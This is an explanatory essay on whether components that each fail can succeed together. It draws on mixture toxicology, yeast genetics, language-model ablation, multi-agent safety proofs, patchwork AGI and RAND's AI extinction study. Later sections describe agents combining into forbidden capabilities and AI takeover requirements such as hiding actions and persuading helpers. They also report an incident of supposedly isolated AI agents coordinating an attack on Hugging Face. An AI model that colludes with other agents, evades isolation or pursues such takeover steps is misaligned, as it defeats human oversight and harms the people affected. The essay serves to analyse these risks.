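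Kortenkamp compared the no observed effect concentration (NOEC) for one form of the pesticide DDT with a curve fitted to all the measurements from a test of how fast human breast cancer cells multiplied. According to the curve, the NOEC produced about 9 per cent of the maximum effect, which the experiment was too noisy to distinguish from zero. If eight unrelated chemicals each produced a 9 per cent effect at their NOECs, independent action alone would predict a joint effect of 53 per cent.

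Even much smaller effects accumulate if there are enough of them. Kortenkamp calculates that 100 independently acting chemicals would together produce 63 per cent of the maximum effect if each produced 1 per cent, and 9.5 per cent if each produced 0.1 per cent. No ordinary toxicity test could detect an effect of 0.1 per cent.

A NOEC also tends to be higher when the experiment is worse, because real effects fail to reach statistical significance if researchers test few concentrations or their measurements vary a lot. Kortenkamp therefore treats a NOEC as a boundary below which a test can neither confirm nor exclude an effect. EC1 values avoid part of this problem, but researchers have to read them off a fitted curve rather than measure them directly, so they depend on the shape of the curve at doses where there is little data.

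Small doses of several chemicals do not always add up to an effective dose. *Mind the gap* applied dose addition to 22 chemicals that block male hormones, using the concentrations found in human blood. At average concentrations, the total was 48 times too low to produce a 10 per cent effect. Producing that effect at the same concentrations would take 1,056 such chemicals, and the paper describes finding that many in human tissue as doubtful. At the high end of human exposure, however, the total was only 2.6 times too low, and about 57 chemicals would be enough.

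### How often mixtures exceed the prediction

Toxicologists call a mixture *synergistic* if its effect is greater than their additive model predicts, which is a looser sense than the one in information theory. *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures* (Martin, Scholze and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,220 mixture experiments. About a quarter were reported as synergistic, a quarter as *antagonistic*, meaning that the effect was smaller than predicted, and a quarter as additive. The reviewers recalculated 388 of the claims of synergy or antagonism. In most of them, the dose that produced the effect was within a factor of two of the additive prediction, which is about as much as results vary between laboratories. Only 78 of the 388, or 20 per cent, were synergies that differed from the prediction by more than a factor of two.

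*Quantifying Synergy* (Cedergreen, 2014), an earlier review, used the same twofold criterion. It found synergy in 7 per cent of 194 pesticide pairs and in 26 per cent of 136 pairs of antifoulants, the chemicals that keep barnacles and algae off ships. The rate for 21 pairs of metals was lower than either.

Other reviews report much higher rates. *Quantifying synergistic interactions* looked at animals exposed to both a chemical and a parasite, and found synergy in 77 per cent of combinations. But it counted any excess over the predicted number of deaths as synergy, however small. If every combination had been exactly additive, random error alone would have put about half of them above the prediction. The paper advises caution about the figure. The average excess mortality of around 13 per cent is harder to dismiss.

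It also reports that recent reviews of pesticide mixtures in bees found synergy almost every time. Most of those mixtures included a chemical that disables the enzymes bees use to break down poisons. The pill that protects another drug from an enzyme in the gut works the same way. The researchers had good reason to expect synergy from these mixtures, so the rate partly reflects which mixtures they chose to test. Selection may also bias the estimates downward, because about two-thirds of the experiments in Martin and colleagues' collection had no more than two components and could not have revealed an effect that needs three.

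Researchers still disagree about how common synergy is at the concentrations people encounter. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* notes that most reports of synergy come from experiments at higher concentrations, but cites recent work that found it within the range of human exposure.

A finding that synergy is rare does not show that a mixture is harmless whenever each of its components is. The mixture of eight chemicals had an effect even though each component's dose was too low to produce a detectable effect on its own. Dose addition predicted the mixture's effect correctly, so these reviews would count it as additive, not synergistic.

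A European guideline, *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk*, says that nobody could test every mixture, and recommends predicting a mixture's effects from those of its components on the assumption of additivity. If additivity usually holds, tests of single chemicals can support a conclusion about the whole mixture, but only if they supply a curve that relates dose to effect. A list of chemicals that each passed at some concentration would not be enough.

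### Genes a cell can spare

Baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes. Deleting any one of about 1,000 of them kills the cell under standard laboratory conditions, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions* (Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues, 2018). The cell can survive the loss of any one of the other 5,000 or so. Deleting any one of roughly 1,000 of these slows its growth, but in most cases the loss has little effect.

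Two gene deletions can together kill a cell that would survive either one alone. Geneticists call this *synthetic lethality*. It often happens because the two genes support different ways of doing the same job, and the cell needs only one of them. Cancer researchers look for such pairs because a tumour may already have lost one of the genes. A drug that disables the other would then kill the tumour's cells and spare healthy ones.

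Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) tested most pairs of yeast genes for *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They used robots to cross strains with different mutations, then measured the size of the resulting colonies. Cells cannot live without their essential genes, so the team used versions of those genes that work only partly at a chosen temperature. They made about 23 million double mutants from 5,416 genes. This is more than the 14.7 million possible pairs because they tried several versions of many essential genes and tested some pairs twice.

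To decide whether two mutations interact, the team compared the double mutant's growth rate with the product of the two single mutants' growth rates. If one mutation reduces growth to 90 per cent of normal and the other to 80 per cent, the expected rate for the double mutant is 72 per cent. If it grows at 50 per cent, the interaction is −0.22. The main analysis counted statistically significant differences larger than 0.08.

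Of the 23 million double mutants, about 550,000 (2.4 per cent) grew worse than expected and about 350,000 (1.5 per cent) grew better. The remaining 96 per cent or so showed no interaction. Lethal pairs are much rarer. Kuzmin and colleagues put the number of synthetic lethal pairs among non-essential genes at about 10,000. Since 5,000 genes form 12.5 million pairs, about one pair in 1,250 is lethal.

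Kuzmin and colleagues checked one set of their results in detail and estimated that the screen misses about 40 per cent of real interactions and that about 20 per cent of those it reports are false. Correcting the 2.4 per cent figure for both errors would raise it to about 3.2 per cent, so most pairs would still not interact.

Interactions are also unevenly distributed. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as non-essential ones. Half of the pairs of essential genes whose proteins bind to each other had a harmful interaction. Someone who knows which genes work together can therefore predict where many of the interactions will be. About 1,000 genes showed few interactions of any kind. Costanzo and colleagues suggest that some of these might interact only in other environments or strains.

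### Three deletions at a time

Six thousand genes form about 18 million pairs but 36 billion triples, too many to make. Kuzmin and colleagues therefore made a sample of 195,666 triple mutants. They crossed 151 double mutants, chosen to represent different kinds of gene pair, with about 1,200 strains that each had one further mutation.

To count as a three-way interaction, a triple mutant had to do worse than the three single mutations *and* the three pairs would lead one to expect. If *f* is growth relative to normal and ε is the interaction of a pair, their score is

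τ = *f*₁₂₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ − ε₁₂*f*₃ − ε₁₃*f*₂ − ε₂₃*f*₁.

The experiments found 3,196 harmful three-gene interactions, in 1.6 per cent of the triples. About two-thirds of these worsened an existing interaction between two of the genes. The other third, about one triple in 180, appeared where tests of the genes in pairs had shown no interaction. Testing every gene singly and then in pairs would have given no warning of these.

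Three-way interactions were about 25 per cent weaker than two-way ones on average. They were also less common. The team estimates that they occur in about 1 per cent of triples across the genome, compared with about 3 per cent of pairs. But there are so many more triples than pairs that the team still expects about 100 times as many three-way interactions in total. The team considers this estimate conservative, but it is extrapolated from 151 pairs and could be quite inaccurate.

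The formula is also disputed. *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis* reanalyses these data and calls the score "chimeric" because it combines a multiplicative model of growth with subtracted corrections for the pairs. The choice of formula can change the sign of the interaction. If each of three deletions alone leaves growth at 100 per cent and each pair reduces it to 70, the formula above predicts 10 per cent for the triple (100 minus three losses of 30), whereas multiplying the three pairs gives 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. A triple mutant that grows at 25 per cent is then better than expected by the first method and worse than expected by the second. The choice affects the number of three-way interactions found, but not the measured growth or the fact that most of the damage needs more than one deletion.

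The yeast results also bear on how small a genome could be. Only about 20 per cent of yeast genes are indispensable when deleted one at a time, but Kuzmin and colleagues estimate that a minimal genome would need more than 70 per cent of the genes once two-way interactions are taken into account. With three-way interactions as well, a genome that supports nearly normal growth might need almost all of them. Biologists building a minimal genome for the bacterium *Mycoplasma mycoides* also could not make a living cell until they had dealt with combinations of genes that had each seemed dispensable but were lethal to delete together.

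Removing one part at a time works much better when a capability needs every part. Taylor and Ehrenreich (2014), in *Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait*, studied an unusual colony shape in yeast that depends on variants at five places in the genome. At each place, they found one gene whose deletion abolished the shape, so five single deletions were enough to show that all five genes mattered. If all five variants are necessary, a researcher who started with none of them and added them in every possible combination would fail with 30 of the 31 combinations. But Taylor and Ehrenreich could use deletions only because a cross between two strains had already produced yeast with all five variants.

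Nobody has surveyed larger combinations of genes on the same scale. *Highly Combinatorial Genetic Interaction Analysis Reveals a Multi-Drug Transporter Influence Network* cites individual studies that found effects involving four, five, seven and more than twenty genes. These studies show that large combinations can matter, but they don't establish how often.

### Backup components in language models

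Researchers who study language models use a similar method. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each containing *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words, and a further processing block called an MLP. To find out what a component does, researchers *ablate* it, meaning they replace its output with something uninformative, such as its output on an unrelated text. If the model's answer stays the same, the component may still have contributed to it.

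*The Hydra Effect* (2023) gave an early reason to doubt that ruling out each channel separately rules out a combination. It found that when one attention layer was ablated, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favours networks that still work with parts missing.

The same paper found that some late MLP layers normally reduce the score of the word the model is most likely to choose. If these layers reduce the score less after an ablation has lowered it, the score partly recovers even though no backup has taken over the ablated layer's function. An unchanged answer could therefore come from redundancy, as in synthetic lethality, or from this smaller reduction by the late layers.

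*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much other components compensate when a single head is ablated in Pythia-1B, a small model by current standards. Suppose a head directly adds 2 points to the score of the correct next word. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the score by 2. If the score falls by only 0.5, other components have made up the remaining 1.5, which researchers call *self-repair*. This happened for many heads in the later layers, but a small, noticeable drop usually remained. A researcher who ablates such a head alone can therefore still detect it by recording the score, but may miss it by recording only whether the model's answer changed.

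A *circuit* is the part of a model's network that performs a particular task, and researchers can search for circuits automatically. A more recent paper, *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), describes the connections in a circuit as three kinds of logic gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions.

In an OR gate, either of two inputs, A and B, is enough to produce the behaviour, but a search that works by removal keeps only one of them in the circuit. If it tries removing A first, it finds no change and discards A. When it then tries removing B, the behaviour fails, so it keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead.

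The paper proposes using both one-at-a-time designs, *noising* and *denoising*. Noising corrupts one part of a working model, which reveals the inputs to an AND gate because losing any one of them stops the behaviour. Denoising restores one part of a corrupted model, which reveals the inputs to an OR gate because restoring any one of them brings the behaviour back.

To compare the methods, the researchers removed whole circuits and measured how much the model's behaviour changed. If a circuit contains everything that performs a task, removing it should leave the model unable to do the task. Circuits found by noising alone were less complete than circuits found by noising and denoising together. The researchers also repeated the search 30 times with different random starting points. The circuits varied less between runs when the search used both noising and denoising, as one would expect if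 noising alone kept an arbitrary input from each OR gate.

Using both designs solves the problem for AND and OR gates, which correspond to the first two rows of the table of pumps. A component that needs any two of three inputs belongs in the third row. If its output is all or nothing, corrupting just one input or restoring just one changes nothing, so neither noising nor denoising would reveal any of the three. Corrupting two inputs together would reveal them. These studies do not report how often such components occur in language models, or what share of all pairs of components matter jointly.

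### Rare pairs in large sets

Of these studies, only the yeast screen comes close to testing every pair, so it gives the best evidence that most pairs do not interact. Its percentages are not directly comparable with those for chemicals. A yeast pair counts as interacting if growth differs from the prediction by more than 8 percentage points, while the two large chemical reviews require a twofold difference in dose.

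Deleting a large set of genes can be dangerous even when few pairs are lethal. If someone deletes 50 non-essential yeast genes chosen at random, those genes form 1,225 pairs. About one pair in 1,250 is lethal, so the set contains about one lethal pair on average. If lethal pairs were spread evenly, about six in ten such sets would contain at least one. They aren't, so the true share is probably lower, but it would still be much higher than the one in 1,250 for a single pair.

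Three-way interactions account for a growing part of the danger as sets of deletions get larger. If about 3 per cent of pairs and 1 per cent of triples have harmful interactions, a set of 50 deletions contains on average about 37 harmful pairs and 196 harmful triples. A set of ten contains on average 1.35 harmful pairs and 1.2 harmful triples. Tests of pairs therefore reveal most of the harmful interactions in a small set, but a shrinking share as the set grows. Three-way interactions are weaker on average, so they cause a smaller share of the damage than these counts suggest.

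Even a successful test of a combination supports only a limited conclusion. Silva and colleagues showed that eight chemicals together were enough to produce an effect, but not that all eight were needed, since seven might have done nearly as well. A lethal double deletion shows that a cell under those conditions needs at least one of the two genes, but not that either gene, or both, could keep the cell alive without the thousands of others.

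Removal experiments also require a system that already works. The geneticists had living cells, and the researchers who ablated language models had models that gave the right answer. An investigator who wants to show that a capability does not exist has no working system to remove parts from, and can only combine channels and see whether the capability appears.

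## Where does the gap appear in claims about AI?

People who assess AI systems often want to show that something cannot happen. Someone might argue that a system is safe because each of its components is safe, that AI lacks general capability because no single system has it, or that AI could not cause human extinction because no single way of doing so would be enough. In all three arguments, the combination is ruled out because each part has been ruled out separately.

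### Safe components in an unsafe system

Many AI products now consist of several *agents*, AI models that use tools such as search engines and databases to carry out tasks. A developer might test each agent separately, find that none can do anything forbidden, and conclude that the product is safe. Spera (2026) gives a formal argument against this inference in *Safety is Non-Compositional*.

Spera uses "capability" for anything a system can do, including both the channels and the effects they produce. In an ordinary network diagram, a rule connecting capabilities is an arrow from one to another, meaning the first is enough to get the second. Spera replaces these arrows with *hyperedges*, which can start from several capabilities at once and so can represent conjunctive rules.

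The *closure* of a system's starting capabilities contains those capabilities and all others it can gain from them. To compute it, we apply every rule whose required capabilities are all present, add the results, and repeat until a round adds nothing new. This process always ends because there are only finitely many capabilities to add. A system is unsafe if its closure contains a forbidden capability.

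Spera's counterexample has the same structure as the two-key box. It has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule, by which u₁ and u₂ together give f. Suppose f is forbidden, one agent has only u₁, and another has only u₂. Neither agent can apply the rule alone, so their closures are {u₁} and {u₂}. Neither closure contains f, so each agent is safe. If the agents work together, the rule adds f. Their joint closure is {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is unsafe.

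The example needs a conjunctive rule. If every rule started from a single capability, we could trace any capability in the closure back along a chain of rules to one capability that some agent had at the start. That agent could have followed the same chain alone, so combining safe agents would always be safe.

The rule that combines two agents' capabilities may apply only after several earlier steps. Spera describes a travel-booking system with twelve capabilities and eight rules. Suppose one agent can interpret a customer's request and another can retrieve the customer's profile. Interpreting the request enables a flight search, a hotel search and a visa check. Comparing prices requires both searches and the profile, and booking a flight requires the price comparison and the visa check. Further rules add capabilities such as booking a hotel, arranging insurance and producing an itinerary.

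| Starting capabilities | Number of capabilities in the closure |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the request | 4 |
| Retrieving the profile | 1 |
| Both | 12 |

If the customer has not authorised any booking, each agent is safe alone but the two are unsafe together. No rule requires both of their starting capabilities, so a reviewer who looked for such a rule would find nothing. The reviewer has to compute the closure to see the problem.

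The same reasoning applies to groups of any size. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal sufficient set for something forbidden, but finding all such sets can be difficult.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. Logicians used the same kind of closure in the 1970s, and computer security researchers have studied for decades how permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Spera aims to apply these ideas to AI agents.

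Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem goes further than the example supports. A developer could refuse every agent that has u₁, and then no combination of agents could reach f. This rule is stricter than refusing only agents that can reach f alone, and it would also turn away agents that would never have worked alongside one with u₂.

Spera also claims to prove that capabilities bring diminishing returns, so a capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. The three-capability example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to an empty set gains one capability, u₂ itself, but adding it to {u₁} gains two, u₂ and f. The paper uses the claim to guarantee that choosing capabilities one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most, comes close to the best possible choice. That guarantee also fails, because this method can miss two capabilities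 that add little separately but a great deal together.

Spera proposes a safety audit with a similar flaw. The audit lists each capability that would complete a rule if the system gained that capability alone. The proof that the audit is complete assumes that this list includes every safe addition. But if a rule needs two capabilities and the system has neither, gaining either one does not complete the rule, so that rule puts neither on the list.

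Every capability in this model is monotone, so removing one never makes a safe system unsafe. A product that relies on a monitor to block forbidden actions does not fit the model, because removing the monitor could make the product unsafe.

### What the 42.6 per cent measures

Spera also tried to measure how often joint requirements occur in practice, using 900 traces from two public collections, ToolBench and TaskBench. Each trace records the tools involved in a task. Of the 900, 383 contained at least one joint requirement, or 42.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8). The rate was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench.

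A trace counted if some step needed several earlier capabilities together and no chain of single-input rules led to it. TaskBench includes labels showing which tools depend on which, while for ToolBench a program inferred the dependencies. Two people also labelled 50 of the ToolBench traces by hand, and their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

That score shows that the two people recognised joint requirements consistently, but not how often the program was right. Spera accepts that the program may have systematically counted too many or too few. The confidence interval reflects only the number of traces, so it does not account for this kind of error. Spera plans to repeat the count on two more collections, one of which includes tasks that formally specify what each action requires, but the paper reports no results for them.

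Even if the 42.6 per cent is accurate, it does not measure danger, because a joint requirement can be harmless. Comparing prices, for example, may require both a flight search and a hotel search. A trace would illustrate the theorem only if the result were forbidden and the requirements were divided among agents that were each safe alone. The count included traces whether or not they met these conditions. Spera says the results show that joint requirements are common, not that any safety incident occurred. A low percentage would not have been reassuring either, because a single conjunctive rule is enough to make a system unsafe.

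For a second measurement, Spera simulated a planner that can malfunction by starting a step before all of its requirements are ready. When steps finished at different times, the planner did this in 38.2 per cent of cases with joint requirements. A travel system that makes this mistake, for example by trying to compare prices too early, is unreliable rather than dangerous.

The paper is a preprint whose only author, Spera, works for the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's verification method. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in the conclusion that testing components is not enough. This hardly matters for the three-capability proof, which a reader can check in a minute, but it matters more for the 42.6 per cent figure, because Spera's own team did the counting.

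### Approving agents one at a time

*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that no list of approved agents can get every pair right, so a developer cannot fully fix the problem by improving the list.

The proof needs only four agents, which can send each other messages. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops, and sender 2 sends the number 2 and stops. Receiver 1 does something forbidden if it receives a 1 and otherwise stops, and receiver 2 does the same if it receives a 2. Each agent is safe alone, because the senders never do anything forbidden and a receiver on its own gets no number.

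| | Receiver 1 | Receiver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sender 1 | Unsafe | Safe |
| Sender 2 | Safe | Unsafe |

No list of agents can be drawn up so that two agents are safe together exactly when both are on it. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, as are sender 2 and receiver 1, so all four would have to be on the list. But sender 1 and receiver 1 are unsafe together. As with the one-time pad, safety depends on whether the two numbers match.

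A cautious list can still guarantee safety. If a developer refuses both receivers, the remaining agents are safe in any combination, but the developer loses the two harmless pairs. Any list must therefore either allow an unsafe pair or exclude a safe one. How much a developer loses by being cautious depends on how many useful agents resemble the receivers, which the proof does not cover.

The result also depends on what it means to test an agent alone. Franco and Gershenson call an agent safe in isolation if it does nothing forbidden when no other agents are present. Someone who sent receiver 1 a series of numbers would soon discover what it does, because there are only two possible messages. Real agents exchange long texts and files, and nobody can try them all.

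### General capability without a general agent

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that can do any task that people routinely do. A researcher might test every existing system, find that each one fails at some of these tasks, and conclude that AGI does not exist. But *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general capability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. The paper calls this *patchwork AGI*.

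For example, four AI agents can work together on a financial report. The first searches for company filings and market news, the second extracts the figures, and the third runs code to look for trends. The fourth divides up the work and writes the summary. The group can produce the report even if none of its members could do so alone.

General capability is easier to spread across a group than most other capabilities, because it consists of being able to do many different tasks. Suppose ten agents can each do a different tenth of the tasks. None of them is general, but someone who sends each task to the right agent can get them all done without the agents having to cooperate. The financial report is more demanding, because the agents have to use each other's results.

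Tomašev and colleagues give several reasons to expect such groups. Individual models can solve very hard problems yet make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. Developers often surround a model with software that improves it at one kind of work, sometimes at the expense of others. Specialised agents are also cheaper, and most tasks do not justify the price of the most capable model, so businesses have a reason to buy narrower ones. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. A better program for assigning tasks could suddenly make the whole group more capable, even if none of the agents had changed.

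This argument relies on the agents having different weaknesses. The paper counts it as an advantage that many agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to have conflicting aims. But copies also have the same weaknesses, so if one cannot do a task, none of them can, unless they have different tools or can divide the task into parts that they can manage.

The evidence about individual models has also changed since the paper appeared. The paper cites tests in which most models could not reliably complete software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026, METR, which measures this, put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If individual models keep improving, one of them might become general before any group does. But better models also make better groups, so this progress does not show which will come first.

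The main objections concern coordination between agents. Tomašev and colleagues accept that if connecting agents remains expensive, there will be few connections and patchwork AGI will take longer to appear. Among 100 agents, 4,950 pairs might need to communicate. The paper suggests that a single agent could coordinate all the others directly, which would take only 99 connections. However, that agent would need to understand enough of the others' work to notice when the parts do not fit together.

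Errors also accumulate, as they do in a chain of arguments. If each of 20 independent steps goes right 95 per cent of the time, all 20 go right only about 36 per cent of the time. A single agent doing the same steps has this problem too, but a team also has to hand work over, and each handover can add another mistake.

But a team can include an agent that checks the others. Suppose it catches nine in ten errors, has those steps redone until it accepts them, and never rejects correct work. The chance that all 20 steps end up right then rises to about 90 per cent. A checker built on the same model as the other agents might catch far fewer errors, because it could be prone to the same mistakes.

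Tomašev and colleagues do not report an experiment comparing teams with single agents. A fair comparison would give both the same total amount of computing. Otherwise, a team of four might beat a single agent only because it used four times as much computing.

Some recent evidence suggests that large groups of agents can coordinate. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. This shows the risk of ruling out a combination by arguing that nobody can assemble it, as in the example of the two keys in different cities. It does not show that the group could do something that no single agent could.

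Tomašev and colleagues suggest that people could recognise patchwork AGI by looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They add that such a group might include people, which makes the criterion much easier to meet, since a group that includes people can already do what people do. They therefore count a group with people in it as patchwork AGI only in a weaker sense, and only if the agents set the goals and coordinate the work while people do narrow tasks for them.

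### Three routes to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, disease and climate change as possible routes to extinction, which they defined as the death of every human being rather than the collapse of society. They considered whether an AI could succeed, but not whether it would try.

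This hypothesis covers every possible scenario, including combinations of routes, so studying three routes could not prove it. But a single convincing scenario would refute it, so it made sense to examine the threats people mention most often.

The team reached different verdicts on the three routes. It judged that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of them. It considered disease a plausible threat, but that verdict already depends on a combination. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that several diseases together could probably kill nearly everyone exposed to them, though communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle.

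The team concluded that people could survive an acceleration of ordinary warming, but that much stronger greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer concludes overall that causing human extinction would be very hard for an AI but not impossible.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND found that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Someone who read only that might think RAND had ruled out all three routes, when it had left two of them open.

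The team also identified four requirements that an AI would have to meet on any route. It would have to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing the last survivors would take further action after society had collapsed. The team concluded that an AI that lacked any of these would fail. If the requirements are common to every route, they also apply to combinations of routes, so the study does not rely only on examining each route separately. Vermeer adds that someone could plausibly build an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to.

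The separate verdicts do not show what would happen if two disasters occurred together. Suppose one person in 10,000, or about 800,000 people, would survive each disaster alone. If surviving one had nothing to do with surviving the other, only about 80 people would survive both, far fewer than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks would be enough for recovery. But if the same remote communities survived both, about 800,000 people would remain. Remote communities probably have an advantage in many kinds of disaster, so multiplying the two survival rates could greatly exaggerate the danger, though estimates for each disaster alone cannot determine by how much.

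Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the route to extinction matters little once people have lost control to an AI. Past genocides show that whoever controls a population can destroy it without advanced technology. On this view, an AI in control could turn some people against others. People would probably never regain control, so the AI would not need to hurry, and no single act would have to cause extinction.

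One reader replied that this changes the question, because losing control to an AI would not make nuclear weapons more able to kill everyone, and RAND had deliberately limited its study to techniques that might cause extinction. The reply seems right about nuclear weapons alone, but a conclusion about one technique does not cover an AI that could use many of them over a long period.

RAND's critics assume that the AI has already taken control, which comes close to assuming that it meets RAND's requirements for controlling physical systems and getting people to help. RAND and its critics may therefore disagree more about how likely such an AI is to exist than about what it could do.

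## When does failure of each part imply failure of the set?

RAND's four requirements apply to every route to extinction, so they can rule out combinations that nobody has examined. Facts about how parts combine can also rule out combinations. Two classical wires that each have zero capacity also have zero capacity together if their noise is independent, and pieces of evidence that are each irrelevant are also irrelevant together if they are conditionally independent. In all these cases, we need to know more than that each part fails to conclude that the set fails.

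### Rules that need only one thing

Suppose a rumour is going round an office, and each person who hears it always repeats it to the same few colleagues. If it never reaches Carl when it starts with Anna alone or with Ben alone, it won't reach him when it starts with both, because nobody needs to hear it twice before repeating it.

The same reasoning explains why Spera's counterexample needs a conjunctive rule. In terms of closures, if every rule has only one precondition, then for any sets *A* and *B*

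cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*),

where ∪ joins two sets into one. To prove this, call the right-hand side *U*. If a rule's one precondition is in *U*, it is in cl(*A*) or cl(*B*), and the rule's result is in the same closure, so no rule leads out of *U*. Everything that *A* and *B* reach together is therefore in *U*, and the two together certainly reach whatever either reaches alone.

Adding one set at a time extends the result to any number of sets. Spera states the equation only for closures that do not overlap, but the proof does not need that restriction.

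The inference fails if even one person in the office is more cautious. Suppose Dana sits next to Carl and repeats a rumour only after hearing it from two people. If the rumour starts with Anna alone or Ben alone, Dana hears it from one person and keeps quiet, but if it starts with both, she hears it from two and tells Carl.

Some rules have a second precondition that is easy to overlook. "This pill works unless an enzyme destroys it" requires both the pill and the absence of the enzyme, and another pill can bring about that absence. An investigator who wants to use the result has to count absences as preconditions.

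Testing every pair is not enough, even if no rule needs more than two things. Suppose *a* and *b* give *x*, *c* and *d* give *y*, and *x* and *y* give the capability. The capability then needs all four of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, so every single, pair and triple fails. One more layer of such rules could raise the number needed to eight.

If every rule has a single precondition, failure of each part implies failure of the set, but the implication can also hold when a rule has several preconditions. Suppose the rule for opening a door requires both a card and a PIN, but every card has its PIN on the back. Anyone with a card can open the door alone, so two people who each fail to open it must both lack a card, and they will also fail together. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), which translates the same framework into a language for database rules, therefore goes too far in concluding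 that any system with joint requirements will have safe parts that are unsafe together.

### Something that every route needs

A *bottleneck* is a condition that every route to the capability needs. If the condition is absent and no combination of channels can supply it, every set of channels fails.

Alchemists tried for centuries to make gold from cheaper metals. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but do not turn one element into another, so if none of the ingredients contains gold, no mixture of them will produce any, whatever the order or the quantities. This is true even of recipes that nobody has tried. The argument would fail if the channels included a particle accelerator, which can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold by changing the atoms' nuclei.

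Suppose the manager of a chemical store wants to rule out a fire. Every fire needs a source of heat to start it, so she bans matches, disconnects the wiring and checks that nothing in the store is hot. But two of the chemicals react when they mix, and the reaction produces enough heat to set the packaging alight. If both containers leak and the chemicals mix, together they supply the heat that no single item did.

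The manager was right that every fire needs heat, but she checked the chemicals for heat one at a time, which repeats the original error with heat in place of fire. The claim that no combination of them supplies heat is itself a claim of set insufficiency. A bottleneck argument therefore helps only if the claim about the bottleneck is easier to establish than the claim about the capability. It is easier for gold, because one law covers every chemical reaction. To establish it for heat, the manager would have to know how the chemicals react with one another.

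The same proviso applies to RAND's requirements. An AI without control of physical systems might gain it by persuading people who have it.

### Contributions that stay within a budget

When channels accumulate towards a threshold, a limit on their total can rule out every combination. Let *v*(*S*) again be how far a set *S* gets, let *t* be the threshold, and suppose no channel's contribution is negative. Every set fails if two conditions hold:

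- *v*(*S*) is never more than the sum of what the members of *S* contribute alone.
- The contributions of *all* the channels add up to less than *t*.

The second condition, that the contributions add up to less than the threshold, is stricter than requiring each channel to fall short alone. If the threshold is 10, three channels that contribute 3 each total 9 and meet the condition. Three that contribute 4 each total 12 and do not, although each channel still fails alone. The first condition, that the channels' separate effects can be added, fails when one channel removes an obstacle for another. For example, one pill may deliver 10 milligrams of a drug when taken alone and a second pill none, but the two together deliver 100 because the second removes an obstacle for the first.

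### Two anonymous releases

Organisations that publish records about people usually remove the names, but a person's age, sex and postcode may still identify them. One remedy is to make the details vaguer, for example by replacing exact ages with ranges. A release is *k-anonymous* if everyone in it has the same combination of these details as at least *k* − 1 other people in it.

Suppose two hospitals each publish 4-anonymous records. Carol's employer knows that she is 36, where she lives, and that she went to both hospitals about the same illness. The first hospital lists four women in their thirties from her area, one each with asthma, diabetes, epilepsy and migraine. The second lists four women aged 35 to 44, one each with anaemia, arthritis, diabetes and lupus. Each release alone leaves four possible illnesses, but only diabetes is on both lists, so the employer can work out that Carol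 has diabetes.

This is a *composition attack*. Even simple versions work in practice against k-anonymity and several later methods based on it. Each hospital could have checked its own release perfectly and still missed the problem. No one could have found it from the two values of *k* either. If the second list had contained the same four illnesses as the first, *k* would still have been 4 in each, but the employer would have learned nothing from comparing them.

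In 2018 the US Census Bureau tested an attack on statistics it had already published. By combining the statistics with other information, it linked records to 138 million people and confirmed that the links were correct for 52 million, or 17 per cent of the population. The rate in its previous test of this type was 0.0038 per cent.

Researchers disagree about how much loss of privacy such figures show. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* demonstrates a way to infer race and ethnicity from released data. It calls this a "non-attack" and says it is unlikely to be a meaningful loss of privacy. The objection has some merit, because if nearly everyone on a street belongs to one ethnic group, census statistics allow a good guess about any resident, including one who never filled in the form. But the note covers only race and ethnicity, and says that other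 attacks may be more effective.

### Losses that add

A better measure of privacy would count only what a release reveals because a particular person's record is in the data. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard account of such a measure. It applies to procedures that add randomness to what they publish. A procedure is *ε-differentially private* if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record, and for any possible result,

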